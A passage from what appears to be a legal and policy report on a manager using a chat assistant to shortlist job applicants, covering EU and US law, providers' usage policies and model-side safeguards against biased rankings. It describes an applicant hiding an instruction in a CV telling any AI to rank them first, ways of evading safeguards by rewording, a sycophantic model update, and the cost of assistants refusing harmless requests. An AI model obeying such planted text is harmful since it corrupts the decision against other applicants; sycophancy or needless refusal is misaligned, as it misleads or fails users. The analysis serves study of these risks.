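The Court of Justice made that argument much harder in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.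 Otherwise only the lender would owe people an explanation, even though the agency is the one that understands the score.

A chatbot's ranking of twelve applicants plays much the same role as SCHUFA's score. If the manager interviews the top three without reading the CVs, the firm draws strongly on the ranking, and the interviews give the other nine applicants no human review. It shouldn't matter that the manager wrote the prompt, since people also designed SCHUFA's formula. If the manager reads every CV and is prepared to disagree with the ranking, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. The EU's data protection authorities look for meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

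The comparison isn't perfect. According to the German court that referred the case, SCHUFA's scores regularly determined what lenders did. Such a pattern is harder to show from one conversation. SCHUFA also set out to produce scores for lenders, so it made sense to hold it responsible. In the chat example, the firm both obtained the ranking and acted on it, and it is less obvious that the assistant's maker should be held responsible.

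The firm can't easily rely on the exceptions to Article 22. One covers decisions necessary for a contract. The authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them automatically, but a person could read this firm's twelve CVs. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed applying this exception even where a human could have made the decision, which would weaken that objection. Another exception is explicit consent, but the manager didn't ask for it, and applicants may not feel free to refuse. Even where an exception applies, applicants can generally ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

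European applicants can also investigate without first knowing that a chatbot was used. Any of the nine can ask the firm for a copy of her data and, as the Court of Justice decided in *Österreichische Post* (2023), for the identity of those who received it. If Article 22 applies, she can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. A complete reply would name the company behind the assistant, but the firm can give one only if it asks the manager and the manager admits using the assistant.

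### The example and its variants

| Case | Who is responsible | For what | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager with twelve CVs, US federal law | The firm | Intentional discrimination and disparate impact | The applicants; the EEOC, which now avoids disparate-impact cases |
| The same in California | The firm | Discrimination and four years of records; privacy duties only if the firm is large enough | The Civil Rights Department and the applicants; for privacy, the state's privacy agency and Attorney General |
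| The same in Illinois | The firm | Discriminatory effects and failure to give notice | The Department of Human Rights and the applicants |
| The same in Connecticut | The firm | Discrimination; written notice from October 2027 | The state's human rights commission and the applicants; for notice, only the Attorney General |
| The same in the EU | The firm | Discrimination, sharing the CVs unlawfully, and a decision that breaks Article 22 | The applicants; the data protection authority for the GDPR |
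| Manager with a company account | The firm | The same, though the GDPR problem of sharing the CVs is smaller | The same |
| Landlord with one flat, US | The landlord | Housing discrimination, with some exemptions; notice if a consumer report contributed to a refusal | The applicants and housing agencies; mainly regulators for the notice |
| Landlord with one flat, EU | The landlord | Discrimination, sharing applicants' data unlawfully, and possibly Article 22 | The applicants; the data protection authority for the GDPR |
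| Official assessing a benefit claim, US | The agency | Intentional discrimination and an unfair procedure | The claimant; federal agencies where federal money is involved |
| Official assessing a benefit claim, EU | The authority | Sharing the claimant's data unlawfully, and Article 22 unless a law permits the automated decision | The claimant and the data protection authority |
| Job-seeker with her own CV | Nobody | No decision about anyone else | Nobody |

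## What do the assistants' own usage policies forbid?

The companies behind the main chat assistants mostly allow their assistants to be used for hiring, lending and similar decisions, as long as a human checks the result. The manager with twelve CVs may therefore be breaking no rule, or only a rule that the assistant's maker can't check. Colorado's exclusion for chatbots requires a usage policy that prohibits using the assistant's content in consequential decisions, and none of the six policies discussed here clearly does that.

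### "Without human review"

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include employment, housing, credit, insurance, legal matters and essential government services. The rule covers all of OpenAI's services, so it applies to a manager with a free account as well as a firm with a subscription.

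OpenAI doesn't define human review there. A manager who reads the three names the assistant suggested and then sends the invitations has arguably reviewed the output, and it's doubtful that the manager automated anything. The rule fits software that rejects applicants by itself much better than it fits someone asking an assistant a question.

Another clause in the same OpenAI policies might apply to the manager. It forbids evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, and gives profiling as an example. The clause is probably aimed at social scoring, which it also names. Read broadly, it would ban ranking applicants even with human review, because ranking them is profiling in the GDPR's sense, but the employment rule would then permit very little. A manager who asks for "someone energetic who'll fit in" is closer to breaking the clause than one who asks which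 applicants have a forklift licence.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on 17 December 2024, similarly forbids automated decisions that materially harm people's rights "without human supervision" in areas such as employment, finance, housing, insurance and law. Credit isn't listed but presumably falls under finance. The policy applies to anyone using a Google product that refers to it.

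An earlier version of Google's policy listed automated decisions in these areas without mentioning supervision. Yet Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says the rewording added no new policies. If so, Google never counted supervised decisions as automated.

SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) looks like the strictest of the six policies. It comes from the company formerly called xAI and has applied to consumers, developers and businesses since 14 August. It forbids "high-stakes automated decisions" about credit, employment, housing, insurance, legal and other important matters, and makes no exception for human review. But the word "automated" may have the same effect as Google's exception. SpaceXSI also lists these decisions as an example of breaking the law, so a user could argue that the rule covers only decisions that are already illegal.

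Microsoft's current Copilot terms date from 30 September 2026. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to online terms, users must not make consequential decisions affecting anyone's legal, financial or employment rights "without appropriate human oversight" (*Microsoft Copilot Terms of Service*). The summary doesn't mention housing or insurance, although refusing someone a flat could affect their legal or financial rights. Microsoft (2026) says its Services Agreement, which changed on the same day, covers consumer products, so a firm that buys Copilot for its staff would have to check its own contract.

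Meta's rules are the hardest to apply to hiring. Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*, a change log from around March 2026, reports that users of the Meta AI assistant may not ask for medical, financial or legal advice. It also reports that Meta removed six prohibitions from its global AI terms, including one on classifying people by personal traits in ways that lead to unfair treatment. The log's next issue, *Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes*, reports that Meta had since put the six into its global acceptable use policy and split its AI terms into four regional versions.

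None of these clauses is specifically about choosing staff. Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3, a model people can download, does mention employment, credit and housing, but only to forbid discrimination and other unlawful or harmful conduct in those areas, so using the model to draw up a fair shortlist would not break it.

### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is far more specific than the others. It applies to everyone who submits inputs to Claude, including people with personal accounts, and lists the decisions it treats as high-risk. In employment, these include screening, ranking and rejecting candidates, and decisions about promotions, pay, performance reviews and dismissals. The list also covers approving loans, pricing insurance, ranking rental applications, deciding who gets public benefits, and advising people on their legal rights.

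Users may have Claude make recommendations on all of these if they meet two conditions:

1. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone acts on it, and must have the authority to change it.
2. The user must clearly tell the person concerned that AI helped produce the decision. The user need not name Claude or Anthropic.

A manager who invites the three applicants Claude picked without opening the CVs or telling anyone about the AI breaks both conditions. Reading the CVs properly would probably satisfy the first, because someone who hires for their own team should have the experience to judge the ranking. The manager would still have to tell all twelve applicants about the AI.

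On paper, this gives applicants more protection than most laws in force. It also binds people whom the EU's AI Act probably exempts, such as parents choosing a nanny, because it has no exception for private users. A landlord with one flat has to meet the same two conditions as a large letting agency.

Anthropic's high-risk rules exclude summaries and internal analysis that are "not the ultimate" recommendation, so they don't cover a table of the applicants' qualifications. The ranking is harder to exclude as internal analysis, even though the manager made the final choice, because the policy lists ranking candidates as a high-risk use in its own right. Where the law permits, the official can grant a benefit in full without human review of Claude's recommendation, but a refusal or a reduced amount requires that review.

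These rules took effect on 12 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications, and Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the high-risk duties are unchanged. The change looks bigger for employers, because Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see. A manager who ranks CVs inside a firm doesn't show the ranking to consumers, so the 2025 requirements arguably didn't apply. An older Anthropic policy banned automated decisions about employment and housing outright.

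### Why human review fails Colorado's test

A policy that allows a ranking once a human has reviewed it sets a condition on that use but doesn't prohibit it. Colorado's law mainly covers decisions that humans make with a tool's help, so much of what the policy would have to forbid is reviewed use.

| Company | Rule on decisions about people | Whom it binds | Date | Does it meet Colorado's condition? |
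| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | No automation of high-stakes actions without human review | All users | 20 November 2026 | No |
| Anthropic | Qualified human review, and disclosure to the person concerned | All users | 12 November 2026 | No |
| Google | No harmful automated decisions without human supervision | Users of products that refer to the policy | 17 December 2024 | No |
| Microsoft | No consequential decisions without appropriate human oversight | Consumers | 30 September 2026 | No |
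| SpaceXSI | No high-stakes automated decisions | Consumers, developers and businesses | 14 August 2026 | Doubtful |
| Meta | No known rule on hiring as such; limits on professional advice and on classifying people | Users of Meta AI, with regional versions | Around March 2026 | Probably not |

Meta's terms have at times come closest to Colorado's wording. *You can now use Meta AI on Instagram and Facebook* quotes a version that said users "should not" let outputs "inform professional advice or decisions" about medicine, finance or law. "Inform" covers decisions that a human makes, but "should not" is closer to advice than to a prohibition, and the sentence left out hiring and housing.

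Any company can qualify for the exclusion on this point by changing its policy. That weakens the objection that legislators can't have meant to write an exclusion that no popular assistant qualifies for, though ZwillGen, for one, did expect most general-purpose chatbots to fall outside the Act. Four of the six have issued new terms since the governor signed the Act in May, and none of those four clearly adopted the prohibition it describes.

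This may make the dispute over whose intention counts irrelevant for the manager's firm. An employer can fully comply with OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules and still have all of a Colorado deployer's duties, so complying with the policy does not guarantee compliance with the law.

The company has less at stake because, even without the exclusion, it would have almost no obligations to the firm as long as its marketing and contracts don't present the assistant as a tool for consequential decisions. A complete ban could also put off business customers who want help with HR. The company therefore has little reason to rewrite its policy for its users' sake.

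A complete ban wouldn't necessarily help applicants either. If Anthropic replaced its two conditions with a ban on all use in hiring, applicants would lose the disclosure that the policy now requires. If the law firms' reading of Colorado's Act is right, the ban would also put Claude outside the Act, and a manager who ignored the ban would have no duties to applicants under the Act.

A firm might also meet the second condition through its own staff policy, if that policy forbids using chatbots to choose people. The Act requires the technology to be "subject to" an acceptable use policy but doesn't specify whose. This argument would help a firm only if its manager had broken the policy, and a court might be reluctant to let an employer escape its duties through a ban it didn't enforce.

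### What the companies promote

A usage policy is only one piece of evidence about what a company intends. In April 2026, people noticed that Copilot's terms described it as being "for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice (Windows Central, *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*). Microsoft was selling Copilot to corporate customers at the time (TechBriefly, *Microsoft faces backlash over Copilot warning in its own terms*, 2026). A spokesperson called the line "legacy language" that no longer reflected how people use the product, and promised to change it. It would be hard to argue from such a disclaimer that Microsoft did not intend people to use Copilot for serious work.

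The other companies have a different problem, because their policies openly provide for use in hiring. Anthropic's 2025 announcement described "employment-related use of Claude" as needing extra safeguards, and its current policy describes acceptable ways for employers to rank candidates. A provider that permits a use under conditions may not want it, but has not consistently ruled it out, as the European Commission's draft guidelines would require. If the Commission keeps that test, the policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are some of the best evidence that hiring is among their assistants' intended purposes.

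OpenAI's *Business terms* neither promote nor exclude use in hiring. They make the customer solely responsible for using the outputs and for deciding whether the outputs suit its "use case", with human review "as appropriate".

DLA Piper finds that providers' marketing commonly mentions HR, but such marketing doesn't always promote consequential decisions. A template for writing interview questions, for example, leaves the choice of applicants to the recruiter. A guide with a prompt for scoring CVs against a job description promotes exactly what the manager did, and would badly undermine any claim that the company never intended such use. A ready-made custom assistant for comparing candidates would be even stronger evidence of intent, because someone has configured it for that task. If the company's customers built it, though, it would be better evidence of their intentions than of the company's.

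### How the companies enforce their rules

The companies describe enforcement in similar terms. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page, says that Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, notifies users of confirmed violations, and may restrict accounts after repeated violations. Anthropic may warn users, slow their access, or suspend or close their accounts. Microsoft may also block prompts that break its terms. Google and OpenAI let users appeal.

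Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That total covers violations of every kind, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has ever banned anyone for ranking job applicants. The examples of misuse on Google's help page include fraud, privacy violations and attempts to bypass safety protections, but not automated decisions about people.

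Companies probably do little to enforce these rules, because the violations happen outside the chat. Most of these policies allow a manager to ask for the best three applicants. The manager breaks the rules by failing to review the answer or, with Claude, by failing to tell the applicants that AI was used. A system that scans conversations could easily recognise a request to rank CVs, but it couldn't detect either failure. A complete ban would be easier to enforce because the request itself would be the violation, though the company might still mistake a researcher's test for a real vacancy.

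Until November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register applications built on its models, which let it learn about some uses in advance. According to its changelog, it then replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. Registration would not have worked for a manager using a chat assistant, but it could have revealed a CV-screening product before anyone used it on applicants.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that many developers also use training based on human feedback to make their models less likely to produce outputs that violate their policies. For hiring, this works only if the company wants the assistant to refuse, and a company whose policy permits reviewed rankings has no reason to want that.

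### What a contract cannot do for the applicants

A usage policy is part of a contract between the company and the user, so the nine rejected applicants are not parties to it. In most legal systems, an outsider can enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give the outsider a right. An applicant's lawyer would quote Anthropic's statement that its high-risk requirements "are meant to protect individuals". But a company can want to protect people without giving them a right to sue, and a court would probably need clearer evidence that the parties meant to give one.

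The firm may not be a party to the policy either, because if the manager uses a personal account, only the manager has accepted it. The assistant's provider can close that account, but it can't make the firm reopen the shortlist, explain the rejections or pay compensation.

The company can also waive its own rules. OpenAI grants some partners exceptions case by case, and Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. Such an agreement could cover the agency where the official assesses benefit claims, and the claimants would have no say in it. They also could not stop the company from changing the policy for everyone, as Anthropic did when it dropped its ban on automated employment decisions.

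An applicant who sues the firm under discrimination law might still find the policy useful. If the manager skipped a review that the assistant's maker required, the firm will find it harder to claim that it chose carefully. But the applicant first has to find out which assistant the manager used.

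## What could the assistant itself do, and does it work?

A general assistant could probably improve the manager's shortlist by asking what the job requires and by withholding its recommendation until the manager has read the CVs, though the evidence for both steps is indirect. Warnings seem less likely to help much. The assistant also can't inform the nine rejected applicants, from inside the chat, that the manager used AI.

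Model-side safeguards are assistant behaviours or product features that protect the person a decision is about. They can reach a manager who has never read the usage policy, and they work even if the firm doesn't know about the chat. The assistant first has to recognise that a request concerns a real decision about someone else. It can then ask for job-related criteria, disregard protected traits such as race, compare applicants without ranking them, and say how uncertain its answer is. It can also have the manager judge first, mention legal duties, provide a record of the conversation, or decline.

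### What a reply could look like

Suppose the vacancy is for a warehouse shift supervisor. The manager pastes in the job advertisement and the twelve CVs and asks for the best three. An assistant with most of these safeguards might reply:

> I can help, but I'd rather not start with a top three, because this looks like a real vacancy and the people I leave out may not get a second look. If you tell me it's only an exercise, I'll just answer. What does this person have to be able to do in the first month? Going by your advertisement, I'd suggest a forklift licence, experience of running a shift, and being free for early starts, but you can correct that list. I won't count names, ages, photos or career breaks. Once you've confirmed the list, I'll make a table quoting what I can find in each CV on each point, with "not stated" where I find nothing. I suggest you read it next to the CVs and write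 down your own three, and then I'll point out anyone you may have overlooked. I can't check whether the CVs are true, and where applicants are close, my view might change if you gave me the CVs in another order. Depending on where you and the applicants are, you may have to tell them you used AI, and some may be able to ask for a person to look again. Your firm may also have rules about putting CVs into a chatbot, so I'd suggest checking with whoever handles HR before you go further. You can export this chat as a record of how you decided.

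The assistant has not refused the request, but a manager who wanted three names in ten seconds now has an hour of reading to do. Whether a company would want its assistant to answer this way depends partly on how the company weighs the user's wishes against other people's interests.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in its public Model Spec. It announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant professional norms and attending to the circumstances of those affected. Those affected here include the rejected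 applicants.

Under the Spec, though, the final decision is the user's. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on requests the user might regret. The model should consider how the user would respond to "overlooked consequences" or to a chance to think more deliberately, and it can raise these points. But it should not act on a guess about what the user would decide after reflection. This supports a reply that suggests criteria and a second look, but gives little support for continuing to withhold the top three if the manager still wants them after reading that reply.

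The Spec also ranks instructions by authority. Under the previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), nobody in a conversation can override the "root" rules, but users can switch off many of the defaults below them. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy essentially unchanged, but notes that OpenAI has moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level. This matters most when the assistant acts by itself, for example by emailing the rejections.

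Under its red-line principles, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged, OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion". OpenAI is unlikely to have meant nine rejections for one vacancy. The principle appears beside manipulation and the erosion of civic participation, which suggests something more deliberate, though one could argue that the same model excludes people at scale when it ranks applicants for thousands of managers.

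Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. The Decoder quotes the constitution's objection to "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability" and its instruction to treat users as intelligent adults "capable of deciding what is good for them". That is a good rule for the job-seeker asking about her own prospects, but it doesn't settle the manager's case, because the manager is deciding what happens to twelve other people. The constitution lists Anthropic, businesses that build on Claude, and users as the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh. The applicants are not on that list, although under the constitution, Claude should also consider the interests of people outside it.

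ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that Anthropic gives Claude supplementary instructions on sensitive subjects such as medical advice. Anthropic could quite easily add instructions on hiring, since its usage policy already requires human review and disclosure. Claude would only have to remind the manager of both requirements when they apply.

Both documents set out how the assistants should behave and are not evidence of how they do behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025) finds significant gaps between what developers promise in such documents and how their models behave. Its example is an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which the Spec prohibited. An assistant with that fault would be a poor check on a manager who already has a favourite.

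### Recognising a real decision

*TrustMI* (2026), a paper on how far assistants trust their users, defines the kind of request at issue. A request has "third-party stakes" if it will affect a particular person other than the user, and the assistant knows about that person only from what the user has told it. One example is a user who wants help wording a complaint to the landlord about a neighbour. The paper separates these requests from those where the risk is the user's own, such as a request about resigning without notice.

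The twelve CVs meet only half of the definition, because the applicants wrote them and the assistant doesn't have to rely on the manager's word alone. A landlord who types that a prospective tenant "seemed shifty at the viewing" meets all of it. The assistant cannot hear the tenant's account, so the best it can do is ask for facts such as references and income.

Twelve CVs next to a job advertisement strongly suggest a real vacancy, but an HR trainer might paste in the same material for a course, or a researcher might use it to test the assistant for bias. There doesn't seem to be a published test of how reliably current assistants tell these cases apart. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models usually identified the study's name-swapped applications as a fairness test, which shows that models pick up such cues, but those applications were unusually easy to spot.

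Even an accurate recogniser would raise many false alarms, because most conversations at work don't involve choosing between people. If 50 out of 10,000 work conversations involve such a choice, a recogniser that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 45 real decisions and 199 other conversations. Only 18% of its alarms would be correct. If the assistant refused after every alarm, it would turn away about four people with harmless requests for every manager it stopped. If it asked about criteria instead, the 199 people wrongly flagged would each lose a few seconds.

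A manager can also avoid the safeguard by rewording the request. Calling the applicants characters in a novel might work, as might pasting each CV into a new chat and asking for a score out of 100, since no single conversation would then contain a choice between applicants. The reply above makes evasion easier by offering to skip everything if the vacancy isn't real. That seems acceptable because the safeguard is for managers who haven't thought about what they are doing, and a stricter version in which the assistant disbelieved users would mainly annoy the trainer and the researcher.

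The assistant also has to recognise which words are the manager's, because an applicant could hide a line in a CV telling any AI system to rank the applicant first. Under the 2025 Model Spec, quoted or untrusted text has no authority, so the model should not follow that line. But unquoted plain text in the user's message does have authority, and a manager who pastes twelve CVs directly below the request may not mark where the request ends. Uploading the CVs as files would make the boundary clearer.

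### Asking what the job requires

Once the assistant has recognised the decision, it can ask for criteria. *EADC* (2026) tests whether models identify compliance risks that a request doesn't explicitly mention. In its hiring examples, the risks include using an applicant's previous salary or availability on religious holidays as a stand-in for reliability. A sample answer removes salary from the scoring and uses only skills, experience, required qualifications, work authorisation, legally relevant location, and availability.

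Availability is on the list of acceptable criteria, but it becomes a proxy for religion if the employer asks about religious holidays. A warehouse that ships every Saturday may really need a supervisor that day. An assistant can ask whether the requirement is genuine and whether colleagues could swap shifts, but it has to accept the manager's answer.

Agreed criteria also let the manager check the assistant's work. When Roy and colleagues removed qualifications from CVs in their tests, some models failed to notice most of the removals. A table with a quotation in each cell exposes many such mistakes. If the assistant enters "not stated" under the forklift licence for an applicant who has one, the manager can find the licence in the CV. The manager cannot check a score of 72 in this way. The criteria would also give the firm something to put in a notice or an explanation, which "the best three"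 does not.

### Telling the model to be fair

An assistant's maker could try to keep the reply's promise not to count names or ages by adding a standing instruction against discrimination. Early results were encouraging. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time, on 9,450 yes-or-no questions. The questions covered 70 decisions, from job offers to parole, and varied the age, race and gender of the person in each. Compared with a 60-year-old white man, the model favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people older than 60.

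Tamkin and colleagues then added various sentences to the questions. Two that worked particularly well were a statement that considering protected characteristics was illegal and a request to decide as if those characteristics had been removed from the profile. With these, the average discrimination score fell to about 0.15, while the model's answers remained about 92% correlated with its original ones.

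The score is a difference in log odds, where the log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If the model gives the 60-year-old white man a 50% probability of a yes, a score of 0.15 means the other person gets 1 / (1 + e^−0.15), or about 53.7%. The remaining gap can therefore be nearly 4 percentage points, which is small but no smaller than the racial gaps that Gao and colleagues measured in later models without any such instruction. The 92% shows that the added sentences changed the answers little, but not that the answers were good, because the questions had no correct answers.

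The test also differed from real hiring. Most profiles were a paragraph long, and Tamkin and colleagues looked only at the model's answers, not at what people did with them. They warned that putting a human in an advisory role is not a sufficient guardrail.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that anti-bias instructions can stop working when the request becomes more realistic. The researchers had models screen job applicants under four such instructions, some of them long and detailed. In simple requests, the instructions kept measured bias close to zero. The researchers then kept the instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the rates at which GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended an interview differed by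 race by 6 to 9 percentage points.

That gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but it came back when the researchers told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Every gap that appeared favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, and removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The bias depends on combinations of details that few people would expect to matter. A manager who describes the firm's culture and wants only the best applicants supplies similar details, and even asking for three out of twelve is fairly selective.

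The 2025 models that Karvonen and Marks tested are now well over a year old, and it is unclear whether current models would still react to a company description as those did. Karvonen and Marks also mostly left out detailed job descriptions, which a real manager would probably include and which might anchor the model's judgement. Training may have achieved more than instructions have, since Gao and colleagues found no significant racial gap in OpenAI's 2026 model.

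A manager who asks the assistant for its reasons learns little about whether the shortlist is fair, even if the explanation for each rejection is sensible. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. Its written reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs that still contained subtle social and cultural markers. Asking for a rationale made some models fairer and others less fair, with no significant trend in either direction.

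### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks's alternative is to make a protected trait unavailable to the model while it decides. A language model turns each word or piece of a word into long lists of numbers, called activations. Traits such as gender often correspond to a direction in the space that these numbers describe. Karvonen and Marks found the direction for a trait by running the model on texts about two groups and subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. Then, whenever the model processed a CV, they moved each activation along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

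For one trait, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v is the original activation, u is the direction with length 1, v·u is the activation's position along it, and b is the midpoint. Suppose the two groups' averages lie at 2 and 4, so that b is 3. An activation at 3.8 moves back by 0.8, and one at 2.1 moves forward by 0.9. Both end up at 3, and nothing changes at right angles to u, so most of what the model has encoded about the applicant's experience should survive.

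On four open models, which outsiders can modify, this edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the CV hinted at race only through a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse College, even though the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of artificial examples. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than half a percentage point for two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

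Editing the model's internals is a more promising safeguard against discrimination than adding another sentence to the instructions. But it requires access to those internals, so it is up to the assistant's maker, and Karvonen and Marks couldn't test it on the commercial models. A general assistant also can't run permanently with gender edited out, since the next user may ask about pregnancy or equal pay. The maker would have to switch the edit on for decisions about people, which brings back the problem of recognising those decisions. The edit also removes only the traits for which someone has found a direction in the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks tested race (Black and White applicants) and gender (men and women), but not age, disability or caste. The edit also wouldn't stop a model from favouring whichever CV comes last.

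### Comparing applicants without ranking them

*Small Changes, Big Impact* also found that most results were closer to equal treatment when models chose between two applicants at a time than when they scored everyone and shortlisted the highest. With scores, a shift of a point or two can decide who gets the top score and therefore an interview.

Comparing twelve applicants two at a time takes 66 comparisons. Roy and colleagues found that the order of two CVs can change which one wins, so the assistant should make each comparison in both orders, for a total of 132. No manager would do this by hand, but software could do it in the background. But the result would still be a ranking, and the manager might trust it more because more work went into it.

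A table of facts leaves more of the judgement to the manager and is more likely to stay outside Colorado's law. Its weakness is that the manager can then ask the assistant who looks best.

Current assistants may not be good at waiting for a user's response before they act. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested 19 models on simulated users, including an impatient traveller who wants a brief reason and a chance to respond before the assistant makes an irrevocable choice. Over 1,128 judgements, the models earned an average of 62.1% of the credit for meeting that need, compared with at least 80% for every other need in the test. GPT-5.5 recorded a choice in 19 of its 67 first replies to this type of user, and 11 of those choices were wrong. These results come from simulated users booking trips, so they may not apply to real people making hiring decisions, but the example reply above depends on the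 same kind of pause.

If the manager does insist on three names, the assistant can at least show how firm each choice is by repeating the request with the CVs in a different order each time. This is more useful than a general warning that it may be wrong, which applies to every answer. Suppose that, in ten runs, applicant A makes the top three ten times, B nine times, C and D four times each, and E three times. The assistant can then report that A and B are clear choices and that third place is close to a toss-up between C, D and E. The manager might then interview all five. This method takes ten times as much computing, and it detects only unstable answers. If the model marked down the same applicant for a bad reason in every run, the result would still look certain.

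### Having the manager judge first

The reply asks the manager to write down three names before the assistant comments. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested similar designs with 199 people, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw its recommendation and an explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait, or ask to see the advice. Those who faced one of these extra steps followed wrong advice less often, though the problem didn't disappear. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which is a problem for a company whose users can easily switch to another assistant.

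*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) reports a drawback of judging first. In its experiment, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step didn't slow them down, but they considered the advice less useful.

Judging first makes people more independent, but whether that improves the decision depends on whether the person or the assistant is better at the task. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes research in which deferring to job tests tended to produce better hires, but a chat assistant has only the same twelve CVs as the manager. There is no good evidence that it reads them better than someone who knows the job, so independence seems worth having here.

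The three names are also useful evidence of an independent decision under Colorado's draft rules. But a manager in a hurry can type any three names to get the assistant's answer, and the assistant can't detect when this happens.

### Warnings and legal reminders

A warning is the easiest safeguard to add and the easiest to remove. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022, but in fewer than 1% in 2025. No regulator had to approve the change, and most users probably didn't notice it. A company could remove a warning about hiring just as quietly.

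The loss may not matter much if the warning was only general. Doubting the AI's advice only partly protected applicants in Wilson, Sim and colleagues' experiment. A manager can act on a specific warning. If the assistant points out that the seventh CV doesn't mention a licence and that it has assumed they have none, the manager can phone the applicant and ask.

Legal reminders are specific, but they can be wrong. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tests assistants on questions about the EU AI Act. One question, close to the manager's situation, is about a company that wants to use a high-risk system for something outside its intended purpose. Another is whether the Act fully applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. One assistant's answer to the second question mentioned systems for public authorities but, in the judge's view, left out the EU's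 large-scale IT systems. Such an answer sounds complete to a reader who doesn't know the Act.

Such advice goes out of date fast. The Digital Omnibus changed when the high-risk duties for hiring start, so an assistant that still gives the date in that question is wrong. In Colorado, it is unsettled whether the law covers general assistants. The assistant also usually doesn't know where the firm is, how many people it employs or where the applicants live, any of which can decide which law applies.

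The most harmful mistake would be to tell the manager that no duties apply, because the applicants could then lose their notice and their chance of a review. Wrongly telling the manager to notify them would only lead the firm to send a few unnecessary emails. The reply above therefore cites no statute and refers the manager to HR. This makes the reply vague, and a manager who is using a personal account to avoid HR will probably ignore the suggestion.

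### Keeping a record without keeping the CVs

An exportable record could contain the manager's request, the agreed criteria, the order of the CVs, the model's version, the table, and the three names the manager chose before and after seeing the assistant's comments. That would cover much of what Colorado and California expect an employer to keep. But in the example, only the manager can export the record, and the manager will not be keen to hand over evidence of unapproved use.

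The record also creates a privacy problem, because another company may hold twelve people's employment histories for as long as the chat exists. The exported version could refer to applicants by number and leave out the CVs, which the firm already has. That would make the export safer to share, but the copies in the chat would remain.

An assistant can advise the manager to remove names and addresses before pasting CVs, but by the time the assistant replies, its maker has already received them. Only a safeguard that runs before the CVs are sent would help, such as an app feature that detects them and removes personal details. Even that wouldn't make the applicants anonymous, because the CVs could still contain revealing information like the markers in *Small Changes, Big Impact* and the colleges in Karvonen and Marks's experiment.

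### Declining

The assistant has the clearest reason to decline when a criterion is unlawful. If the manager asks for "someone young", the assistant should leave age out, explain why, and help with the rest. OpenAI's Spec seems to support this. Mowshowitz reports that the new version puts more emphasis on violations of the law as a purpose of root rules, which users can't override. Refusing the whole request would do less good, since the manager would still have a vacancy to fill and still prefer young applicants.

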